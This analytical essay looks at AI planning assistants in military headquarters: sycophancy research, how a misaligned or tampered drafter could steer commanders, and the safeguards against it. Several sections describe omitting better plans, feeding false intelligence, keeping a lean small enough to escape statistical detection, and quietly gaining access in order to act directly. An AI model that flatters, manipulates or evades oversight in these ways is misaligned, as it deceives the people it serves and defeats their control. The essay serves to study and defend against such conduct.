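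Human ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models at each major stage of training. After learning from large amounts of text and example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterwards. This is compatible with the finding by Shapira and colleagues, who explain how preference training increases an existing tendency. But an army that left out the ratings would probably still get a sycophantic drafter.

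### How sycophantic are the models?

The best-known measurements come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers gave 11 models requests for personal advice and found that, on average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. When users described harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed 47% of them.

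Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people like to argue. The comparison on the 2,000 posts is also skewed because the researchers chose posts on which the human verdict was already negative. But in the donation experiment, a newer ChatGPT affirmed people's choices far more often than live human advisers did, so Reddit doesn't fully explain the difference.

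Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect on 2,405 people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model ended the discussion about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment, participants read identical replies that they believed came from either a person or an AI system, and the label did not significantly change either result.

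However, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A commander who believes that a machine must be impartial because it has no career could therefore be more easily swayed by its flattery.

Developers have tried to fix the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, because it had become too flattering. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which compares sycophancy in 106 models, cites documentation of a later training reward designed specifically to reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. They haven't tested that exact penalty, but cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires software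 that can recognize agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give in may also fail to change its mind when it should. If a commander knows that a road has flooded, the model should drop its plan to use that road. A military test should therefore include both good and bad objections. *SYCON Bench*, a test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), covers half of this by measuring how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure from the user.

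### Handing the commander's opinion back

A self-interested staff steers the commander towards the option it prefers, while a sycophantic AI drafter shifts its advice towards the option the commander prefers.

In the earlier example, the best plan was worth 80 points and the drafter wanted one worth 70. Suppose the commander already prefers a plan worth 60 that he or she mistakenly thinks is worth 78. A staff that wants the 70-point plan has to expose that mistake. Even if the staff leaves out every better plan, the commander ends up with one worth 70, which is 10 points less than the best plan.

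A sycophantic drafter would confirm the figure of 78 and recommend the commander's favourite. With a deference margin of 5, the commander would follow that recommendation even with the 80 on the same slide, and lose 20 points. The drafter has imposed no preference of its own, and the commander would have chosen the same plan without a briefing. But the mistake now looks better supported, because it has passed through a planning process that was supposed to catch it.

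The result depends on how good the commander's first idea was. An experienced commander whose instincts are usually sound may decide better with a sycophantic drafter than with a staff that has a strong agenda. When many headquarters use the same model, sycophancy also weakens the bias they share, because each set of options leans towards its own commander's view. That benefit disappears if the commanders all took their opinion from the same superior.

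A model can also repeat other people's opinions back to them in the headquarters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites research in which models supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given. An operations officer and a logistics officer who consult the same model separately might both come to the briefing believing that an impartial adviser agrees with them.

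A commander can check for this by asking for one set of plans based on the mission alone and another after giving guidance. If the casualty estimate drops in the second set and no facts have changed, the model has probably adjusted it to suit the commander.

### Whose careers still depend on the advice?

An officer with a career has to write the drafter's standing instructions. If the general is known to dislike night attacks, the officer may tell the software to avoid them, or may describe risk in a way that has the same effect. The officer is then acting as Prendergast's yes-man through the software. Such an instruction affects every briefing until somebody changes it, whereas a staff officer who flatters the general affects only one. But the instruction is written down, so an inspector can examine it more easily than an officer's motives.

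The office that approves the tool also has a reputation to protect. Choosing the same model as every other headquarters is safe, because if it fails, the office shares the blame instead of having to explain an unusual choice alone. This kind of herding, which Scharfstein and Stein described among managers, could leave an army with a single supplier even if some of its officials privately doubted the product.

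Vendors want to sell, and Che and colleagues use a seller as an example of an adviser who gains nothing if the buyer buys nothing. Flattery helps sales. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. The researchers argue that developers therefore have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. If an army renewed contracts based on commanders' satisfaction, it would in effect promote the most agreeable model, much as it might promote an agreeable major.

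Armies could buy tools on grounds other than user satisfaction. For example, they could test a tool on past battles and exercises where the commander's first idea was wrong, and count how often the tool challenged it. Little public information exists on how defence ministries weigh user satisfaction against tests like this, so it is unclear how strong the commercial pressure to please users is.

### What replaces punishment when the advice is bad?

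Punishing an officer removes a bad adviser and warns the others. An army can also remove a bad model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, but this changes other models only if the people who build, approve and instruct them heed the warning.

Withdrawing a model is also harder than dismissing an officer. A general can replace one planner and keep the rest of the staff. But if 100 headquarters depend on one model, withdrawing it mid-campaign could do more damage than its bad advice, so officials would have a strong reason to keep it. An army could be stricter if it kept an older version ready or trained staffs to plan without the software.

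A model builds up a track record much faster than a person. An officer might make ten major recommendations in one posting. If the officer's long-run rate of sound recommendations were 65%, the rate observed over those ten would typically be off by about 15 percentage points by chance, so superiors could easily mistake luck for ability. The same model in 100 headquarters would make 1,000 recommendations, and the typical error would be about 1.5 points. The record becomes much less useful when the vendor releases a new version. It also covers only the plans that commanders carried out, so a model that regularly omitted better options could still have an excellent record.

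Developers can also retrain a model, but only if they know what went wrong. If an attack fails, the cause may be the model's estimate, the officer's instructions, old intelligence or bad luck. To find out which, investigators would need saved copies of the exact version of the model, the instructions and the data it received.

Making the vendor liable for bad advice would give it a reason to test its product before the first failure. No public case appears to have settled whether a company owes anything for a poor military plan that its software drafted and a commander approved. The vendor could argue that the commander was free to choose another option, and the commander could reply that the software had not offered a better one. Liability might also bring back some of the habits of a nervous staff. A company afraid of lawsuits could train its model to recommend whatever other companies'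 models recommend, or to fill each plan with warnings, because both are easier to defend in court.

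## Would a misaligned planner find this format an effective lever?

A misaligned planner is an AI drafter that pursues an aim its commander would not approve. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways this could happen. Developers might reward slightly wrong behavior and so train a system to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. An aim that worked well in training might work badly against an enemy who fights differently. Or an enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its operators when a particular trigger appears.

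A misaligned planner can adapt to the commander's objections. If the commander rejects one set of options, the planner can draft another that serves the same aim. A model with an ordinary bias, such as overrating attacks, shows the same bias whether or not the commander objects.

### What deliberate steering requires

The planner needs a stable aim, because one briefing moves a decision only a little. If the aim changes from week to week, the small shifts cancel out. Current models may not be consistent enough for this. Maier and colleagues conclude from the donation experiment that a model's output doesn't simply reveal stable inner dispositions, because the user helps to shape it. An aim written into the drafter's standing instructions would be steadier, since the model would receive it with every briefing.

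It also helps the planner to know the commander's deference margin. Suppose the margin averages 5 points but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3. If the planner must include a rival plan that leads its favourite by 4 points, the commander will accept the recommendation about 63% of the time. If the rival leads by only 1 point, that rises to about 91%. A planner with a record of the commander's past decisions could estimate the margin fairly well, though it wouldn't need to if it could leave out every better plan.

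How much the planner controls depends on how the headquarters works. In the brigade from the 101st Airborne that developed its plans by hand, an AI system could have influenced the options only through the mission analysis. A system that generates, filters and scores the plans and lays out the slides controls almost everything the commander sees. Even then, a single officer can undo an omission by adding a plan from memory.

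Finally, the planner needs an innocent explanation for whatever it does. Leaving out a plan is easy to explain, because screening requires someone to judge which plans require too many resources. A false fuel figure is riskier, because a logistics officer can check it.

### Why the format would suit such a planner

The commander signs the order, so the planner never has to give one. Units carry out the plan because the commander has lawfully ordered it. If the plan goes badly, an inquiry will probably start with the commander's judgement.

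Each set of options can also look reasonable by itself. Small shifts across many sets add up, as they do when many headquarters share a bias, and a misaligned planner could concentrate them on the decisions that matter most for its goal.

People who are steered may not feel worse off. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers secretly promoted a random fifth of the products in a shopping task, in some cases through a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that, among the 2,012 participants, the persuasive chatbot made people much more likely to choose a promoted e-book than ordinary search placement did. Yet when people could keep the book or take $1, the researchers found no significant sign that those who had talked to the chatbot valued their books less. If commanders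 are no less satisfied with the plans they were steered towards, their complaints won't reveal the steering.

### Why it would be a limited tool

The commander can reject the whole set, and the planner can't force through an option that isn't in it. The planner is also limited in what it can include, because a plan has to pass screening and look better than the alternatives to officers who may have to carry it out. To make a brigade lose a battle, the planner would need a losing plan that looks like the best of three.

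This limits how far the planner can move the decision. In the earlier example with six plans, it could get the 70-point plan chosen by hiding the one worth 80. To get the 45-point plan chosen, it would have to hide nearly every better plan, and an experienced commander would probably think of at least one of them.

Rival drafters can also reveal omitted options, as General Cartwright did during the Afghanistan review. If the recommended plans keep leading to twice the predicted casualties, someone will eventually ask why. But a slightly worse plan is hard to detect from results, because luck affects every battle and the commander never finds out how the omitted plan would have turned out.

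### An assistant with a hidden aim

The best-known experiment on this kind of steering involved decisions about shopping and personal problems. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. The first was neutral, with instructions to act in the user's interest. The second had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden instruction and a list of psychological tactics.

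About half of the participants made financial decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Of the four options in each decision, one suited the needs and budget in the scenario, one might not exist, one was over budget, and one had a low starting price but continuing fees. Participants rated all four, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

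Sabour and colleagues counted a harmful shift when someone's top choice moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. According to the results section, this happened in 61.4% of financial decisions with the hidden-aim assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a gap of about 27 percentage points instead of about 33. The supplementary tables match the results section, so its figures are probably correct. For personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%.

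Adding a list of tactics to the hidden aim made little difference. Harmful shifts occurred in 59.6% of financial decisions with the third assistant, which had both, about the same as with the assistant that had only the hidden aim.

The hidden-aim assistant changed how people valued the four options. It couldn't leave out the best one, because people had already seen them all. Among those who used it for financial decisions, the average rating of its target option rose from 5.5 to 7.0 out of 10, while the best option's fell from 6.4 to 5.8. With the neutral assistant, the best option's rating rose from 6.2 to 7.2. A drafter that could also omit the best option would have had an easier task.

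Few people seem to have noticed the influence. Among those making financial decisions, 13% of people with the hidden-aim assistant mentioned signs of influence without being asked about hidden motives, as did 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. Even so, 87% of the first group and 79% of the second found their assistant helpful.

The trial has serious limits as evidence about commanders. The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were civilians who lost nothing by choosing badly. The neutral assistant gave useful advice, so part of the gap comes from help the other groups didn't get. No group talked to a human adviser with a hidden aim, so the trial can't show whether an AI system steers people better than a dishonest staff officer would.

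Most importantly, the researchers gave the assistant its aim, so the trial doesn't show whether a model would develop one by itself. It is better evidence about a model that an enemy or a dishonest supplier has tampered with, because whoever tampered with it would also have given it an aim.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

No exact replication of the trial appears to have been published, but later experiments tested the same idea. In the largest, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

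In the financial part, people divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then talked to a model that had a covert goal of promoting one of the funds and instructions not to deceive them. Others read cards that also favoured one fund. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 314 of 504 (62%) moved most of their money to the promoted fund after talking to the model, compared with 153 of 435 (35%) after reading the cards.

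The same approach did not beat the cards when the subject was food supplements. The model won over 41% of the people who had started out against its choice, and the cards won over 46%. On public policy, the model won over 46% and the cards 31%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it less engaging, and that the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, may have been unusually persuasive. Either way, success in one subject is a poor guide to success in another, so these results may not carry over to military planning.

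Another version of the model was told to use specific manipulative tactics. In the policy experiment, it used such tactics in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for the version given only a goal, but it was not significantly better at changing people's minds. A drafter may therefore be able to steer people with ordinary arguments, and officers who watch for threats or flattery could miss the influence.

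The participants were still civilians recruited online, but professional training doesn't seem to make people immune to a machine's suggestions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that professionals' judgements shifted towards an AI system's predictions. The shift appeared to be larger under time pressure, and people who reported more experience relied less on the system. An experienced commander with a day to decide may be harder to steer than these experiments suggest, but this may not be true of a commander who is tired and has only ten minutes.

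### Do current models have aims of their own?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways list failures, including misaligned objectives, that they say researchers have observed in experiments with advanced models. Developers' safety tests have found that current models sometimes cheat on tasks, conceal problems or go beyond what the user authorized. Most of these cases come from artificial tests and concern the task the model was given.

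Steering a headquarters would also require a model to maintain a single concealed aim through many separate decisions. There seems to be no public evidence that a model in ordinary use has done this. Google DeepMind's experiment isn't evidence of it, because the researchers chose the goal. Tests can't rule it out either, especially if a model can recognize when it is being tested.

For now, a stable hidden aim is more likely to come from a person than from the model itself. An enemy could corrupt the model, a supplier could make it favour plans that use the supplier's own products, or an officer could add a line to its standing instructions. Safeguards against a misaligned model would also help against all of these people.

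### How many decisions would it take to notice?

Suppose a planner favours one type of plan, such as attacks that rely on air power. An honest drafter would recommend that type in 50% of a certain kind of decision, and the planner recommends it in 60%. An inspector counts the recommendations and wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest drafter and an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. The number of decisions needed is

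*n* = (1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the honest rate and *p*₁ is the planner's. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the top of the fraction is (0.98 + 0.41)², or about 1.94, and the bottom is 0.01. The inspector therefore needs about 194 decisions, or roughly 200. An honest drafter would recommend the favoured type in about 100 of those 200, and the inspector would raise the alarm at around 114.

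The answer depends heavily on how far the planner leans:

| Rate at which the planner recommends the favoured type | Decisions needed | Extra recommendations of that type by then |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 9 |
| 60% | 194 | 19 |
| 55% | 783 | 39 |
| 52.5% | about 3,140 | 78 |

Halving the lean quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it, so a patient planner can influence more decisions before anyone catches it. The last row would also fit a planner that behaves honestly in 19 decisions out of 20 and always recommends its favourite in the twentieth. If the twentieth is always the most important, simply counting the affected decisions will badly understate the harm.

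One headquarters that makes two comparable decisions a week would need almost two years to reach 200 decisions, while a hundred headquarters using the same model would need a week. Sharing a model spreads a hidden aim more widely, but also makes it much easier to detect if someone collects the records in one place.

Real inspectors would have a harder job because they wouldn't know which type of plan to look for. If they checked 20 types at the 5% level, they would expect one false alarm even from an honest drafter. A stricter standard that accounts for all 20 checks raises the number of decisions they need from 194 to about 370.

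They also wouldn't know that the honest rate was 50%. Estimating it from a second drafter working on different problems would take about 390 decisions from each drafter. Giving both drafters the same problems would probably reduce that number. Even a clear result would show only that the drafter leans one way, which an innocent bias could cause.

### Recording the commander's preference first

A commander can write down a preferred approach and the reasons for it before seeing any options. In the donation experiment, the amount people named before talking to an adviser very strongly predicted what they finally gave, but that adviser had no instructions to steer them. Participants in the trials by Sabour and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues also stated their preferences first, and many still changed their minds.

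A commander's written preference may therefore be more useful for detecting influence than for preventing it. If the commander's choices keep shifting in the same direction after the briefing, inspectors can see the pattern without knowing what an honest drafter would have recommended. This works only if the drafter can't see the record. Otherwise a sycophantic model would repeat the preference back, and a misaligned one could use it to calculate how far it had to move the commander.

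Writing down a first idea takes only a few minutes, but the commander may become attached to a poor one. A commander who knows little about the situation will also have little to write down.

Studies of similar methods have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people relied less on a machine's advice when they had to slow down, for example by committing to a judgement before seeing the advice. It also cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk assessments in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

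### Independent second drafts

A second drafter can reveal an omission, but only if it is independent of the first. Another copy of the same model could share the misaligned aim, and a different model could repeat the first one's distortions if it relies on the first one's summary of the situation. A small team of officers working from the original reports would be safer but slower.

A headquarters can catch deliberate omissions without ordering a second draft for every decision. Suppose it orders one for a random fifth of decisions, and a second drafter has a 60% chance of finding a plan that the first deliberately left out. The headquarters then has a 12% chance of catching each omission. Its chance of catching at least one is about 72% after ten omissions and about 92% after 20.

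In the earlier calculation, a planner that leaned 60% towards its favourite had changed about 19 recommendations before the count was likely to expose it. If it did this by leaving out better plans, random second drafts would probably have revealed a missing plan sooner. They would also have given the commander a better plan to use as well as a reason to be suspicious. But honest drafters miss good plans too, so one missing plan justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a hidden aim.

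The planner must not know which decisions will get a second draft. If headquarters ordered second drafts only for major operations, a planner could behave well in those operations and steer the smaller decisions.

### Holding back the recommendation

The staff can discuss the options before anyone sees which one the drafter recommends. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested a related effect by giving people a misleading number, called an anchor, either before or after the information they needed to make an estimate. On average, estimates got 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came afterwards. If a recommendation works like an anchor, showing it later should weaken its influence.

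Talbert proposes a milder version for targeting, in which analysts see the recommendation straight away but see the system's confidence in it only after recording their own judgement. This adds some delay, and Talbert accepts that it may be impractical when a unit has only seconds to defend itself.

The main weakness of holding back the recommendation is that it reduces only the deference margin. If the commander discusses plans that scored 70, 67 and 66 points, the scores alone make it clear which one will be chosen.

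Talbert also proposes that the person who authorizes a strike explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. A comparable requirement showed no clear benefit in an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI system that tried to steer them. Without any protection, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Timely warnings cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other two. With only 150 people divided among five groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

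### Warnings while the commander is deciding

Warnings worked better in a larger experiment. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden objective. People's beliefs moved towards that objective by an average of 15.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 3.3 points among those who, during the conversation, saw explanations of the system's tactics and possible motives.

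Both experiments warned people about a system that really was trying to steer them. In a headquarters, most warnings might be false alarms, and officers could learn to ignore them or come to distrust sound advice. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants who saw the explanations also rated the AI system as less capable and its advice as less helpful. Those lower ratings were appropriate in the experiment but would be harmful with an honest drafter.

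People may also need a warning that identifies the problem, because they rarely notice when they are being steered. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that 80% of their participants didn't flag any manipulative messages. They also cite a shopping experiment in which explicit "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of a chatbot's promotion. Marking a slide "AI-generated" would probably help a commander less than noting that the drafter had rejected a plan with fewer expected casualties.

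### What logs can reveal

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon keep logs and readable records of an AI system's reasoning, and name one person accountable for each engagement in which AI recommends targets or lethal force. Logs make the detection calculation possible, but they need to include the plans the drafter rejected, with their scores, as well as the ones it showed.

Searching the logs for manipulative language is less promising. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) measured how much 1,035 people changed their beliefs during conversations with an AI system, in some of which the AI had a hidden objective. Several automated methods for detecting manipulation were then applied, and almost none of their scores were related to the size of the belief change. The best was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14.

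Software also has trouble recognizing borderline cases. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used to identify manipulative tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Human raters disagreed about the difficult cases too.

Inspectors would probably learn more by comparing decisions. They could check whether the drafter rejects a certain type of plan more often than another drafter does, or whether its casualty estimates are too low mainly for the plans it recommends. These checks require trained people and a central archive, which enemy spies would value because it would show how every commander thinks. A record of the model's reasoning helps only if it is accurate, and a misaligned planner would have a reason to make it look innocent.

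### Would false intelligence or direct action work better?

A planner might falsify the facts behind the options instead of shaping the options themselves. Suppose the best plan, worth 80 points, depends on a bridge. If the planner falsely reports that the bridge is down, the plan fails the feasibility test and honest officers will reject it themselves. An independent second drafter, the safeguard that works best against omission, will reject it too if it uses the same report.

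A misaligned planner can move a commander further by supplying false information than by only drafting options. Drafted options have to look reasonable given the facts, but false information can make a disastrous plan look like the best one available.

False intelligence is easier to disprove than the omission of an option. One photograph can expose a lie about a bridge, whereas a planner that omitted a river crossing can say that the crossing looked too dangerous. To falsify intelligence, the planner also needs access to the reports or a role in summarizing them, and it has to keep its story consistent with other sources. Many drafting systems already summarize intelligence, so a headquarters would be safer if it kept that job separate from drafting the options.

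An enemy can supply false information without tampering with the model that drafts the options. Talbert cites public accounts of Chinese military exercises in which decoys drew the attacking side's strikes away from real equipment, and the attacking side lost about half of its forces. An enemy that can build convincing decoys may not find it worth the trouble to corrupt the model.

Direct action means bypassing the commander, for instance by sending an order or redirecting supplies without approval. It has the greatest immediate effect, because the planner doesn't have to persuade anyone. But it requires access that a drafting tool doesn't need, and a unit that receives a strange order may call to confirm it. Officers can't mistake an unauthorized order for a difference of opinion, and if the planner is caught, it will probably lose its access.

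A misaligned planner could therefore use the option set effectively for an aim that ordinary decisions can serve, such as using more of one company's drones or keeping a war going slightly longer. The option set would be much less useful for an aim that needs a single drastic act, because a commander would have to look at that act and agree to it. A patient planner might use ordinary decisions to prepare for a drastic act, by favouring plans that hand more of the work to software. Each plan could be sensible, and the commander would approve every one, but the planner would gradually gain the access it needs to act directly. A headquarters can guard against this by having people, rather than the AI drafter, decide what its software may do without approval.
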